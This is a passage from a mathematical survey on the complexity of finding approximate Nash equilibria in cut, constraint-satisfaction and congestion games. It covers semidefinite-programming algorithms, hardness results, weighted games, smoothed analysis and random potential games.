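Edges with both ends in $D$ keep their status when the group switches, and edges with one end in $D$ change it. The cut weight of the edges that touch $D$ therefore goes from $c_1 + c_2$ to $u_1 + c_2$, and

$$u_1 + c_2 \leq c_1 + 3c_2 \leq 3(c_1 + c_2).$$

A path of four vertices with three edges of weight 1 attains this ratio. The first vertex is frozen on the left and the last on the right, while the second is on the left and the third on the right, so only the middle edge is cut. A free player who switches alone gains one cut edge and loses another, but if both switch, all three edges are cut. Without frozen players, the ratio is at most 2 because an equilibrium cuts at least half of the total weight. The algorithm has to allow for frozen players because it settles the blocks one after another.

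Both papers treat cut games as a special case of *constraint satisfaction games*. Each player sets one variable to true or false and earns the weight of every satisfied constraint that contains it. A constraint has at most $k$ variables, and whenever it is false, changing any one of them must make it true. "Or" clauses have this property, as do constraints that require an odd number of true variables and constraints that require the variables not to be all equal.

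| Constraints | Bhalgat and colleagues | Caragiannis, Fanelli and Gravin |
|---|---|---|
| any of this kind, up to $k$ variables | $2k-1$ | $k+1$ |
| parity, $k$ odd | $2k-1$ | $k$ |
| not all equal, at least 3 variables | 3 | 2 |
| cut and party affiliation games | 3 | 3 |

All these factors hold up to an arbitrarily small $\epsilon$. For clauses with up to four conditions, a factor just above 5 is reachable if each player maximizes the weight of their satisfied clauses. If each player instead minimizes the weight of their failing clauses, as in the game by Scheder and Tantow, the exact equilibria are the same, but finding an approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete for every factor. For example, a player whose clauses weigh 1,001 might be able to raise the satisfied weight from 1,000 to 1,001, a gain of 0.1 percent. The same move reduces the failing weight from 1 to 0, which is an improvement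 by more than any factor.

### Letting a group switch together

In the path example, selfish moves stop at a third of the possible cut because neither free player gains by switching alone. *Computing better approximate pure Nash equilibria in cut games via semidefinite programming* (Caragiannis and Jiang, 2022) lowered the factor to 2.7371 by letting a whole group switch at once, even if some of its members lose by it. The algorithm still divides the players into blocks. In each phase, players in the higher block make moves that multiply their earnings by a little more than 2.7371, and groups from the next block switch together whenever this raises the cut enough.

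The difficulty is to find a suitable group $R$. It should multiply the cut weight of the edges that touch it by more than $\sigma$, a number slightly above 2.7371. Equivalently, the cut weight after the switch minus $\sigma$ times the cut weight before it should be positive. Each edge contributes its weight times the following:

| Edge at present | Neither end switches | One end switches | Both ends switch |
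|---|---|---|---|
| uncut | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| cut | 0 | $-\sigma$ | $1-\sigma$ |

Finding the best group exactly is as hard as finding the best cut, as one can see by starting with all players on one side. Caragiannis and Jiang therefore relax the choice. Each player $j$ in the block gets a vector $v_j$ of length 1 in a space of many dimensions, and there is one reference vector $\hat v$. If $v_j = \hat v$, the player switches, and if $v_j = -\hat v$, the player stays. All directions in between are allowed too. An uncut edge $jk$ then contributes its weight times $\tfrac12(1 - v_j \cdot v_k)$, and a cut edge contributes its weight times

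$$-\tfrac14\big(3\sigma - 1 + (\sigma-1)\,\hat v \cdot v_j + (\sigma-1)\,\hat v \cdot v_k - (\sigma+1)\,v_j \cdot v_k\big).$$

These formulas agree with the table whenever every vector is $\hat v$ or $-\hat v$. Maximising such a sum is a *semidefinite program*, which computers can solve to high accuracy in polynomial time. A further constraint rules out the solution in which every player stays.

If the maximum is not positive, no group in the block can multiply its part of the cut by more than $\sigma$, because the program's feasible solutions include every actual group. Solving the program once therefore checks all groups, as the block algorithm requires.

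If the maximum is positive, the algorithm must turn the vectors back into a group. The standard method, from Goemans and Williamson's algorithm for Max-Cut, draws a random hyperplane through the origin and puts into $R$ all players whose vectors lie on the same side as $\hat v$. The hyperplane separates two vectors with probability equal to their angle divided by $\pi$. This works badly here because separating the ends of a cut edge is harmful, and the hyperplane separates nearly parallel vectors too often. For example, a player whose vector is 10 degrees away from $-\hat v$ should almost certainly stay, but would switch with probability $10/180$, or 5.6 percent.

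Caragiannis and Jiang first rotate each vector towards or away from $\hat v$, adapting an idea that Feige and Goemans published in 1995. A vector at angle $\theta$ from $\hat v$ moves to the angle

$$f(\theta) = \frac{\pi}{2}(1 - \cos\theta).$$

A player then switches with probability $1 - f(\theta)/\pi = \tfrac12(1+\cos\theta)$, which is 0.76 percent in the example.

The rotation gives up half of the benefit on uncut edges. It separates their ends with at least half the probability that the program's formula suggests. To come out ahead, the algorithm must also separate the ends of a cut edge with at most half the probability given by the penalty formula, with $\rho$ in place of $\sigma$. This second requirement determines the constant. The critical case is a pair of players who should both almost certainly stay, with vectors at small angles $a > b$ from $-\hat v$ and in the same direction.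 The rotation shrinks these angles to about $\pi a^2/4$ and $\pi b^2/4$, so the hyperplane separates the pair with probability about $(a^2-b^2)/4$. For small angles, half of the penalty is about $\big(\rho(a^2+b^2) - (\rho+1)ab\big)/8$. With $t = b/a$, the requirement becomes

$$(\rho+2)\,t^2 - (\rho+1)\,t + (\rho-2) \geq 0.$$

This holds for every $t$ if $(\rho+1)^2 \leq 4(\rho-2)(\rho+2)$, which simplifies to $3\rho^2 - 2\rho - 17 \geq 0$. The smallest such $\rho$ is

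$$\rho = \frac{1+2\sqrt{13}}{3} \approx 2.73703,$$

and 2.7371 is this number rounded up. Caragiannis and Jiang proved the second requirement formally when the three vectors lie in one plane, and checked the other cases by extensive numerical computation.

The algorithm finds a $(2.7371+\epsilon)$-approximate equilibrium with probability at least $1 - 1/n$ in polynomial time, but the polynomial is large. With ten players and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the algorithm draws about 72 billion random hyperplanes each time a group switches, according to the published bound. The factor 2.7371 corresponds to about 1.37 in the congestion game with latency $wx$, where a constant offset makes every factor look smaller. The best algorithm for general linear latencies has a weaker guarantee of 1.61.

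### What is known of hardness

All known hardness results for cut games concern exact equilibria. Poljak showed in 1995 that in graphs with $n$ vertices, each with at most three edges, every sequence of improving flips ends within $O(n^2)$ steps. Elsässer and Tscheuschner proved in *Settling the Complexity of Local Max-Cut (Almost) Completely* (2010) that finding an exact equilibrium is PLS-complete when vertices may have up to five edges. The case of at most four edges is unsettled. According to *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (2023), Monien and Tscheuschner found such graphs on which the flips can take exponentially long, but another method might still be fast.

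No efficient algorithm is known for any constant factor below 2.7371, and no hardness proof is known for any constant factor above 1. Widely spread weights make general congestion games hard to approximate but make cut games easy, because the spanning forest described above gives an exact equilibrium whenever the heaviest edge at each vertex outweighs all the others there combined. To rule out a factor of 1.1 by excluding small gains, a reduction would need vertices where no single edge dominates, yet every improving switch raises the mover's earnings by more than 10 percent. Caragiannis and Jiang suggest strengthening the existing hardness proofs for exact equilibria in graphs with few edges per vertex. Bhalgat and colleagues described it as a major open problem in 2010 whether every factor $1+\epsilon$ is reachable or finding such equilibria is PLS-complete, and the question remains open.

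### The 2026 proof about the best cut

In September 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model proved that approximating Max-Cut within any fixed factor above the Goemans–Williamson constant, about 0.8786, is NP-hard (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Goemans and Williamson's polynomial-time algorithm achieves this constant, so its factor is the best possible in polynomial time unless P = NP. Previously, NP-hardness was known only for factors above $16/17 \approx 0.941$.

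This does not settle the question about equilibria, because an equilibrium can be far from the best cut. In the square with four edges of weight 1, one exact equilibrium cuts only half the weight. A fast algorithm for exact equilibria would therefore not have to approximate the best cut within a factor of 0.8786, so it would not contradict the theorem. Conversely, a nearly optimal cut need not be an approximate equilibrium, since a player with light edges may be on the wrong side.

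The proof even applies to unweighted simple graphs, where local search finds an exact equilibrium quickly. An NP-hardness proof for approximate equilibria is unlikely because the problem is in PLS.

The theorem does limit the block algorithm. In an unweighted graph, all players with at least one edge fall into the first block, and the algorithm begins by finding a state in which no group can increase its part of the cut by a factor of more than $\sigma$. One such group is the players on the wrong side compared with a maximum cut, so the state must cut at least $1/\sigma$ of the maximum. With $\sigma$ below $1/0.8786 \approx 1.138$, this step would solve an NP-hard problem. Caragiannis, Fanelli and Gravin warned in 2014 that the technique has such limits and that equilibria much closer to exact would need a new one. It is still open, even for this technique, whether factors between 1.138 and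 2.7371 can be reached.

### Players of unequal size

Every game so far has an exact equilibrium, and the only obstacle is the time it takes to find one. In a *weighted congestion game*, player $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and a resource's latency depends on the total weight of its users. For example, a lorry may slow a road as much as three cars do. Such a game may have no exact equilibrium.

*Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of games of this kind. One of the smallest has a heavy player of weight 2, a light player of weight 1 and four resources. Resources $a_0$ and $b_0$ have latency $9x$, and $a_1$ and $b_1$ have latency $2x^2$. The heavy player chooses either $\{a_0, a_1\}$ or $\{b_0, b_1\}$, and the light player chooses either $\{a_0, b_1\}$ or $\{b_0, a_1\}$.

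| Heavy player | Light player | Heavy pays | Light pays | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0, a_1$ | $a_0, b_1$ | 27 + 8 = 35 | 27 + 2 = 29 | light, to 27 |
| $a_0, a_1$ | $b_0, a_1$ | 18 + 18 = 36 | 9 + 18 = 27 | heavy, to 35 |
| $b_0, b_1$ | $b_0, a_1$ | 27 + 8 = 35 | 27 + 2 = 29 | light, to 27 |
| $b_0, b_1$ | $a_0, b_1$ | 18 + 18 = 36 | 9 + 18 = 27 | heavy, to 35 |

The two players always share exactly one resource. The heavy player prefers its latency to be $9x$, the light player prefers $2x^2$, and each can choose which it will be. As in matching pennies, the moves cycle forever. If players ignore savings of up to a factor of $36/35$, the second and fourth states become stable.

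Choosing the numbers more carefully gives quadratic games with no $\rho$-approximate equilibrium for any $\rho$ below 1.054. The threshold is 1.107 for degree 3 and 1.153 for degree 4, and Christodoulou and colleagues proved that it is at least $\sqrt d/(2\ln d)$ for large degrees $d$. Large thresholds require many players, because every game with $n$ players has an $n$-approximate equilibrium, even if its latencies are not polynomials. With arbitrary non-decreasing latencies, some games have no $\rho$-approximate equilibrium for $\rho$ up to order $n/\ln n$, so the guarantee of $n$ can be improved by at most a factor of order $\ln n$.

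For polynomials of degree $d$ with non-negative coefficients, the guaranteed factor has fallen from $d!$ to $d+1$ and then to $d$. *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* obtains the first bound by replacing the game with a similar one that has a potential. In the example, sharing a resource with latency $2x^2$ costs $2(2+1)^2 = 18$. The replacement expands the square and gives every term the same coefficient $2!$, so the cost becomes $2 \cdot 2\,(2^2 + 2 \cdot 1 + 1^2) = 28$. The cost of using the resource alone rises from 8 to 16 for the heavy player and from 2 to 4 for the light player. In the replacement game, the light player has a total cost of 31 when sharing a linear resource and 37 when sharing a quadratic one, and the heavy player has 43 and 46. Both prefer to share a linear resource, so the replacement game has an exact equilibrium, which is the first state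 in the table. In the original game, the light player could still reduce its cost in that state by a factor of $29/27 \approx 1.07$. In general, the replacement latency is between 1 and $d!$ times the original, which gives the factor $d!$.

Caragiannis and Fanelli (2019), in *On approximate pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games with polynomial latencies*, obtained the factor $d$ by finding functions that fall with every $d$-move, so any sequence of such moves must end. If the largest weight is at most $W$ times the smallest, an earlier guarantee can be better. Ren and colleagues state it as

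$$\frac{2W(d+1)}{2W+d+1}.$$

This is below $d$ whenever $W < d(d+1)/2$. For quadratic latencies and weights that differ by a factor of at most 2, as in the example, it is $12/7 \approx 1.71$.

For quadratic latencies, the smallest $\rho$ that guarantees a $\rho$-approximate equilibrium lies between 1.054 and 2, but its exact value is unknown. When $\rho$ is below the non-existence thresholds, deciding whether a given game has a $\rho$-approximate equilibrium is NP-complete. To prove this, Christodoulou and colleagues combined a game that has no such equilibrium with players who simulate a Boolean circuit. The combined game has a $\rho$-approximate equilibrium exactly when some input makes the circuit output 1. The argument against NP-hardness in PLS does not apply here because an equilibrium may not exist. The same circuit players also give a hardness result for games in which all weights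 are equal. For polynomial latencies of degree $d$ and any factor below $3^{d/2}$, it is NP-hard to decide whether some approximate equilibrium gives certain players prescribed strategies.

Efficiently computing an approximate equilibrium may require a larger factor than guaranteeing that one exists. *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* gave the first efficient algorithm for arbitrary weights and fixed degree $d \geq 2$, with a factor of $d^{2d+o(d)}$. Feldotto and colleagues later reached $d^{d+o(d)}$ with a randomised algorithm, and Giannakopoulos and colleagues did so with a deterministic one. Ren and colleagues came arbitrarily close to the guaranteed factor above, but only for bounded weights and bounded ratios between the latencies' coefficients. Without these bounds, latencies can differ greatly between resources, which brings back the problem of players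 with very different costs.

### Linear latencies

Weighted games with linear latencies have an exact equilibrium because they have a potential. Let the latency of resource $e$ be $a_e x$, and let $L_e$ be the total weight on it. If each player's cost is their latency times their weight, the potential is

$$\Phi(S) = \frac12 \sum_e a_e \Big( L_e^2 + \sum_{i \text{ on } e} w_i^2 \Big).$$

When a player of weight $w$ joins a resource with load $L$, the resource's term in the potential rises by $\tfrac12 a\big((L+w)^2 - L^2 + w^2\big) = a\,w\,(L+w)$, which is the player's new cost. With higher powers of the load, this increase would depend on the order in which players arrive, so the argument fails.

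Finding an equilibrium is harder when players have different weights. *Node Max-Cut and Computing Equilibria in Linear Weighted Congestion Games* (Fotakis, Kandiros and colleagues, 2019) proves that it is PLS-complete even when all players travel between the same two points and the network is built only from roads in series and in parallel. With equal weights, a greedy algorithm solves these games. The problem is also PLS-complete when every road has latency $x$ and only the players' weights and endpoints differ, whereas players with equal weights would reach an equilibrium in polynomially many best responses.

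The second proof uses a restricted local Max-Cut problem in which each vertex has a weight and each edge's weight is the product of the weights at its ends. These products match the potential, to which two players with weights $w_i$ and $w_j$ add $w_i w_j$ when they share a road with latency $x$. The restriction removes much of the freedom that earlier hardness proofs used, because a vertex counts the same towards every neighbour's decision. Fotakis and colleagues conjecture that their ideas could also prove approximation hard in weighted network games with natural latencies.

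The block algorithm reaches a factor of $(3+\sqrt5)/2 \approx 2.618$ in linear weighted games, compared with 1.61 for equal players. In the worst case, every resource has a single user in the equilibrium and a single user in the best state, so the potential equals the total cost. If this cost is $X^2$ in the equilibrium and $Y^2$ in the best state, the fact that no player wants to switch is enough to give $X^2 \leq XY + Y^2$. The ratio $X/Y$ is then at most the golden ratio, and the cost ratio $X^2/Y^2$ is at most its square, 2.618.

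### The factors so far

"None known" in the last column means that no proof rules out any constant factor above 1. The computable factors hold up to an arbitrarily small $\epsilon$.

| Class of games | Exact equilibrium | Best factor in polynomial time | Hardness of approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One origin and destination, or matroid strategies, equal players | polynomial time | 1 | – |
| Symmetric congestion games with bounded jumps | PLS-complete | 1 | – |
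| Congestion games, linear latencies | PLS-complete | 1.61 | none known |
| Congestion games, degree 2 and 3 | PLS-complete | 3.35 and 8.60 | none known |
| Congestion games, any non-decreasing latencies | PLS-complete | no constant unless all of PLS is easy | PLS-complete for every computable factor |
| Cut and party affiliation games | PLS-complete, even with five edges per vertex | 2.7371 | none known |
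| Constraint satisfaction games, up to $k \geq 3$ variables | PLS-complete | $k+1$ | none known |
| Weighted, linear latencies | exists; PLS-complete | 2.618 | none known |
| Weighted, degree $d \geq 2$ | may not exist; NP-hard to decide | $d^{d+o(d)}$ | existence NP-complete below 1.054 ($d=2$), 1.107 ($d=3$), 1.153 ($d=4$) |
| Weighted, any non-decreasing latencies | may not exist; NP-hard to decide | no constant unless all of PLS is easy | existence NP-hard up to order $n/\ln n$ |

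## Are the hard games typical?

The hard games in the previous sections depend on numbers too precise to measure on a real road, some of them over 2,000 digits long. *Smoothed analysis* tests whether a problem stays hard when the numbers are slightly uncertain. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice although it takes exponential time on some inputs.

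An adversary fixes the structure of the game, such as who may use which resource. For each number in the game, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the adversary also chooses a probability distribution with density at most $\phi$, so the number falls in any given interval of width $\delta$ with probability at most $\phi\delta$. We then draw the numbers independently and measure the expected running time.

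If $\phi = 1$, every number is uniformly random. If $\phi = 1000$, the adversary can confine each number to an interval of width 0.001, which fixes about three decimal digits and leaves the rest random. As $\phi$ grows, the model approaches the worst case. An algorithm runs in *smoothed polynomial time* if its expected running time is polynomial in $\phi$ and the size of the game.

### Cuts in noisy graphs

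Most smoothed-analysis results for potential games began with local Max-Cut and its simplest algorithm, which moves one vertex at a time as long as the cut improves. The edge weights now lie between $-1$ and $1$. In 2010 Elsässer and Tscheuschner proved a weak form of polynomial bound on the number of moves, for Gaussian noise and graphs whose vertices have at most about $\log n$ edges. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (Giannakopoulos, Grosz and Melissourgos, 2024) strengthened this to a polynomial bound on the expected number of moves under any noise of bounded density.

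Their argument shows that every improving move probably raises the cut noticeably. Moving a vertex $v$ changes the cut's value by the weight of the uncut edges at $v$ minus the weight of the cut ones. Fix which of these edges are cut, and fix all the weights except one. The gain then lies between 0 and $\delta$ only if the remaining weight falls in a particular interval of width $\delta$, which has probability at most $\phi\delta$. With at most $\Delta$ edges at each of $n$ vertices, there are at most $2^\Delta n$ cases, so the probability that any move in any cut has a gain this small is at most $2^\Delta n\phi\delta$.

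The value of a cut in a graph with $m$ edges lies between $-m$ and $m$. A sequence of $t$ moves is therefore possible only if some move gains at most $2m/t$, which has probability at most

$$\frac{2^{\Delta+1}\, n\, m\, \phi}{t}.$$

The expected length of the longest sequence is the sum of these probabilities over all $t$. No sequence has more than $2^m$ moves, because each of the $m$ edges is either cut or uncut and the cut's value never repeats. The sum of $1/t$ up to $2^m$ is less than $m+1$, so the expected length is at most $2^{\Delta+1}\,n\,m(m+1)\,\phi$.

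The same bound holds for party affiliation games, since a friendly edge acts like an edge with negative weight. For 100 players with five neighbours each and $\phi = 1000$, the bound is about $4 \times 10^{11}$ moves, compared with $10^{30}$ states. Finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete in the worst case, even with five neighbours. But each additional neighbour doubles the bound, so it is useless if all 100 players affect one another.

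For such dense graphs, Michael Etscheid and Heiko Röglin added the gains from two consecutive moves of the same vertex. Suppose a vertex has 1,000 neighbours and only two of them move, once each, between its own two moves. The weight of every edge to a neighbour that did not move appears in the two gains with opposite signs, so it cancels. The combined gain therefore depends on only two weights, with four possible sign patterns instead of $2^{1000}$.

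One such pair might still have a tiny gain by chance, and there are many possible sequences of moves, so the proof uses many pairs at once. If $r$ of the combined gains are linearly independent, they all lie between 0 and $\delta$ with probability at most $(\phi\delta)^r$. Etscheid and Röglin showed that any $5n$ consecutive moves contain a stretch of length $\ell$, for some $\ell$, with at least about $\ell/\log n$ independent pairs. Every $5n$ moves therefore probably raise the cut by at least $1/(\phi n^{O(\log n)})$, which limits the number of moves to at most $\phi n^{O(\log n)}$. This bound is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning that its exponent grows only logarithmically with $n$.

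Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP*, showed that the estimate $\ell/\log n$ is the best possible for unbroken stretches of moves. They reduced the exponent to $O(\sqrt{\log n})$ by leaving out some of the moves in a stretch while keeping the combined gains of the chosen pairs unchanged. If the hidden constants were 1, the bound for a graph with 1,000 vertices would fall from $10^{30}$ moves to about $3 \times 10^9$.

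Polynomial bounds exist for two further kinds of graph. Angel, Bubeck, Peres and Wei proved the first bound for complete graphs in *Local max-cut in smoothed polynomial time* (2016). Bibak, Carlson and Chandrasekaran lowered its exponent from 15.1 to 7.83 in *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* (2018). Their bound follows because about $2n$ moves raise the cut by at least order $1/(\phi n^{4.83})$, and no cut is worth more than $n^2$. Schwartzman, in *Local Max-Cut on Sparse Graphs* (2023), proved a polynomial bound for graphs that are sparse everywhere, such as planar graphs, even if a few vertices have very many neighbours.

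| Graphs | Noise on | Bound on the number of moves | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most $\Delta$ edges per vertex | existing edges | $O(2^\Delta n m^2 \phi)$ | Giannakopoulos and colleagues |
| complete | all pairs of vertices | $O(\phi n^{7.83})$ | Bibak and colleagues |
| sparse everywhere | existing edges | $\phi$ times a polynomial in $n$ | Schwartzman |
| all | existing edges | $\phi n^{O(\sqrt{\log n})}$ | Chen and colleagues |

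The bound for complete graphs does not cover all graphs. In worst-case analysis, one can treat a missing edge as an edge of weight 0, but noise would turn that 0 into a small positive or negative weight and so connect two players who do not affect each other. In 2023 Schwartzman described proving a polynomial bound for all graphs as a major open problem.

Noise doesn't make every form of local search fast. *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* constructs graphs in which a search that may move up to three vertices at once has sequences of improving moves exponentially long in $\sqrt n$, even if all weights and the starting cut are uniformly random. Adding and subtracting $n$ random weights can approximate almost any moderate number with exponentially small error, so someone who chooses the moves after seeing the weights can find tiny gains. These sequences include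 moves of three vertices where moving one of them alone would gain more, so a search that always takes the largest gain might still be fast.

### Exact equilibria of congestion games

For congestion games, Giannakopoulos and colleagues draw the latency $f_e(x)$ independently for each resource $e$ and number of users $x$. An improvement move lowers the potential by exactly the latency the mover saves, so the Max-Cut argument applies if every such move saves enough. The saving is a difference between sums of latencies, and the proof has to consider every combination of loads that could occur on the resources involved.

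Their bound therefore depends on the number $B$ of resources that a player can leave or join in a single move. With $n$ players, $m$ resources and at most $k$ strategies each, the expected number of improvement moves to an exact equilibrium is

$$O(n^{B+3}\,k^2\,m^2\,\phi).$$

This is polynomial if $B$ is constant, and games with constant $B$ can still be PLS-complete. One example is the Max-Cut game on a graph with at most five edges per vertex. A player who changes sides leaves at most five resources and joins at most five others, so $B = 10$.

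The bound is much weaker for road networks, where two routes may differ in hundreds of roads. Giannakopoulos and colleagues proved a polynomial bound for networks in which each player has polynomially many routes that could ever be a best response, and each of those routes has at most a constant number of roads. Without noise, finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete even in these games.

### Approximate equilibria without structural restrictions

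Giannakopoulos (2024) removed the restriction on $B$ for approximate equilibria in *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games*. The algorithm starts from any state and lets any player make a $(1+\epsilon)$-move until no such move exists. The expected number of moves is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, $\phi$, $n$ and $m$, whatever the players' strategies and the order in which they move. The game needn't be symmetric or have bounded jumps, both of which Chien and Sinclair's theorem requires. FPTAS stands for "fully polynomial-time approximation scheme", a method that reaches every factor $1+\epsilon$ in time polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ and the size of the input.

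A player who makes a $(1+\epsilon)$-move saves more than a share $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$ of their cost, which is at least the smallest latency in the game, $c_{\min}$. The potential never exceeds $nm$, because each latency is at most 1. The number of moves is therefore less than

$$\Big(1+\frac1\epsilon\Big)\frac{nm}{c_{\min}}.$$

The average of $1/c_{\min}$ is infinite, even for a single uniformly random latency, so this bound alone is not enough. But the number of moves is also at most $(n+1)^m$, because no combination of loads can recur. With this cap, the calculation is the same as for Max-Cut. A sequence of $t$ moves requires one of the $nm$ latencies to be below $(1+1/\epsilon)\,nm/t$, and adding up the probabilities gives an expected number of moves of at most

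$$\Big(1+\frac1\epsilon\Big)\,\phi\, n^2m^2\,\big(1 + m\ln(n+1)\big).$$

For 100 players, 100 resources, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\phi = 1000$, this bound is about $5 \times 10^{14}$ moves, while the cap alone is about $10^{200}$. A bound that large is of little practical use, but it grows only polynomially.

For approximate equilibria, the number of strategies and the length of routes no longer matter, because the argument uses only a lower bound on the mover's cost. For exact equilibria, it needs a lower bound on the mover's saving, which can be tiny because it is a difference between sums of many latencies that can nearly cancel.

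Giannakopoulos adapted the noise to other kinds of latency. In the table, the bounds leave out logarithmic factors.

| Latencies | What the noise changes | Expected number of $(1+\epsilon)$-moves |
|---|---|---|
| arbitrary | every value $f_e(x)$ | $\phi n^2m^3/\epsilon$ |
| rising in steps, $D$ steps in all | the height of each step but not its position | $\phi nmD^2/\epsilon$ |
| polynomials of fixed degree $d$, non-negative coefficients | the non-zero coefficients | $\phi n^{d+1}m^3/\epsilon$ |
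| a fixed cost shared equally, $a_e/x$ | the cost $a_e$ | $\phi nm^3/\epsilon$ |

The first kind of noise can make a latency fall when another user arrives, but noise on step heights keeps latencies non-decreasing. For linear latencies, every approximation factor above 1 is reachable under noise, compared with 1.61 in the worst case.

Researchers have also applied smoothed analysis to games without a potential. *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (2025) adds a random cost to each action of each player in a general game. One of its bounds on the expected running time has the number of players times the number of actions in the exponent, so it is far weaker than the bounds above. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) gives algorithms with polynomial smoothed running time for games in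 which two opponents move a token around a graph, with random noise added to the rewards.

### What the noise destroys

The games in which even approximate equilibria are hard to find need latencies on extremely different scales. In Scheder and Tantow's game with $\rho = 2$, each clause weighs a third as much as the next heavier one. If we scale the heaviest weight to 1 and let $\phi = 1000$, only the seven heaviest clauses weigh more than 0.001, the width of the noise. In a game with 1,000 clauses, the other 993 get essentially random weights, so the noise destroys their order, which encodes the original problem.

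The exponentially long play in the game with 30 groups fails for the same reason. With $\rho = 3$, costs in each group are about 200,000 times those in the group below, so noise of a thousandth of the largest latency exceeds any latency that drives moves in the lower groups.

The argument also gives a bound without noise. A player with cost 0 never moves, so a mover's cost is at least the smallest non-zero latency. This makes the number of $(1+\epsilon)$-moves less than $(1+1/\epsilon)\,nm$ times the ratio of the largest latency to the smallest non-zero one. For example, ten players using ten roads with latencies between 1 and 100 minutes make fewer than 110,000 such moves when $\epsilon = 0.1$. In any family of hard games, the ratio of latencies must therefore grow faster than every polynomial. A future hardness proof for linear latencies and a factor such as 1.1 would also need coefficients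 on vastly different scales.

Hard instances for exact equilibria can also rely on exact ties. *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* includes a graph, built in levels of eight vertices, on which single-vertex moves take exponentially long without noise. On level $i$, one vertex has two edges of weight $5 \cdot 8^i$ and an edge of weight 1 to the level below. When the two heavy edges cancel, the edge of weight 1 determines whether the vertex moves, so the vertex stays put until the lower level has finished. On level 30, the heavy edges weigh about $6 \times 10^{27}$, and noise in even the twentieth digit breaks the tie, so the level below no longer affects whether the vertex moves.

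### Is the noise realistic?

The results depend on adding noise of the same absolute size to every latency, even one that is a billionth of the largest. Measurement errors, however, are often proportional to the quantity measured.

Proportional noise does not make the hard games easy. In Scheder and Tantow's game, clause $j$ can be given weight $4^j$ instead of $3^j$, with $\rho$ still equal to 2. If each weight then changes at random by up to 1 percent, it is still more than twice the sum of all smaller weights, because $0.99 \cdot 4^j > 2 \cdot 1.01 \cdot 4^j/3$. The 2-approximate equilibria are therefore the same as before, and finding one is still as hard as any problem in PLS. So the smoothed theorem shows that hard games are rare only when small latencies are as uncertain, in absolute terms, as large ones.

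Adding noise to a designed game is not a way to solve it exactly. In a game with $m$ resources, if the noise changes each latency by at most $1/\phi$, a player's cost changes by at most $m/\phi$, so an exact equilibrium of the noisy game is guaranteed only to be an additive $2m/\phi$-equilibrium of the original. With ten players, ten resources, $\phi = 1000$ and a largest latency of 1, this guarantees that no player can save more than 0.02 by changing strategy alone. Players who ignore savings below 0.02 reach such a state in the original game within 5,000 moves, without any noise.

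Real latencies may also follow a pattern that independent noise would break. In the restricted Max-Cut problem of Fotakis and colleagues, each edge's weight is the product of its endpoints' weights, and separate noise on every edge would produce a graph outside this class. Perturbing the $n$ vertex weights would be more natural, but the bounds for local Max-Cut assume independent edge weights. The bound for approximate equilibria does not need independence. Giannakopoulos assumes it, but the calculation above only adds up the probabilities that individual latencies are small, so it also holds if a rainstorm slows all roads together, as long as each latency on its own has density at most $\phi$.

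Rounding restores ties, but this is harmless if the numbers stay small. If latencies are whole minutes up to 120, ten players on ten roads reach an exact equilibrium within 12,000 moves. The remaining hard cases have exact numbers spread over a very wide range, which could happen if a planner deliberately sets tolls or prices.

### Potentials drawn at random

Another way to define a typical game is to draw the potential of every state independently from the same distribution. In these *random potential games*, equilibria are plentiful. With ten players and ten strategies each, a state has 90 neighbours and is an equilibrium if its potential is the lowest of the 91. This happens with probability $1/91$, so on average about 110 million of the ten billion states are equilibria.

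*Complexity and Optimality of the Best Response Algorithm in Random Potential Games* (Durand and Gaujal, 2016) compares the worst and average cases for players who take turns choosing best responses. With $N$ players and $A$ strategies each, the worst case is $N A^{N-1}$ moves, or ten billion in this example, but the average grows linearly with $N$. Durand and Gaujal also proved that no other local search algorithm is faster on these games.

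Taking turns matters when there are only two players. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) studies play in which all players respond at the same time. With two players and enough actions, play enters a two-state cycle within about 16 rounds with probability at least 99 percent. If the cycle alternates between $(a,b)$ and $(a',b')$, then $(a,b')$ and $(a',b)$ are both equilibria, so either player could end the cycle by repeating their action for one round. In simulations with three or more players, simultaneous play reached an equilibrium quickly, with a probability that approached 1 as the number of actions grew.

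Random potential games are a poor model of congestion games. The example with ten players and ten strategies has ten billion independent potentials, whereas a congestion game with ten players and ten resources has only 100 latency values. Neighbouring states of a congestion game share most of the terms in Rosenthal's sum, so their potentials are close and a long, gradual descent is possible. In a random potential game, each move leads to an independent potential, so players who pick the best of their ten strategies soon bring the potential near its minimum.

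## Does the gap persist when players may randomise?

So far, each player has had to choose a single strategy. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's strategies, from which the player draws independently of the others. In a *mixed equilibrium*, no player can lower their expected cost by changing their own distribution. Every potential game has a pure equilibrium, which is also a mixed equilibrium, so finding a mixed equilibrium cannot be harder than finding a pure one.

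Exact equilibria can be much easier to find when players may randomise. In the Max-Cut game, suppose every player tosses a fair coin to choose a side. Whichever side a player takes, each of their edges is uncut with probability ½, so the expected weight of their uncut edges is half the total and they cannot gain by changing. This exact mixed equilibrium takes no computation, although pure equilibria of the same game are PLS-complete to find.

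In the coin-toss equilibrium, players may want to change sides once they see how the coins landed. In the triangle with weights 3, 2 and 1, the coins produce the stable cut with probability ¼, and otherwise at least one player wants to switch. A mixed equilibrium therefore suits players who must commit at the same time and cannot revise their choices afterwards.

For mixed strategies, researchers usually apply the additive measure to expected payoffs and scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a player may still be able to gain a tenth of the payoff range by switching strategies. Any choice of strategies is an additive 1-equilibrium.

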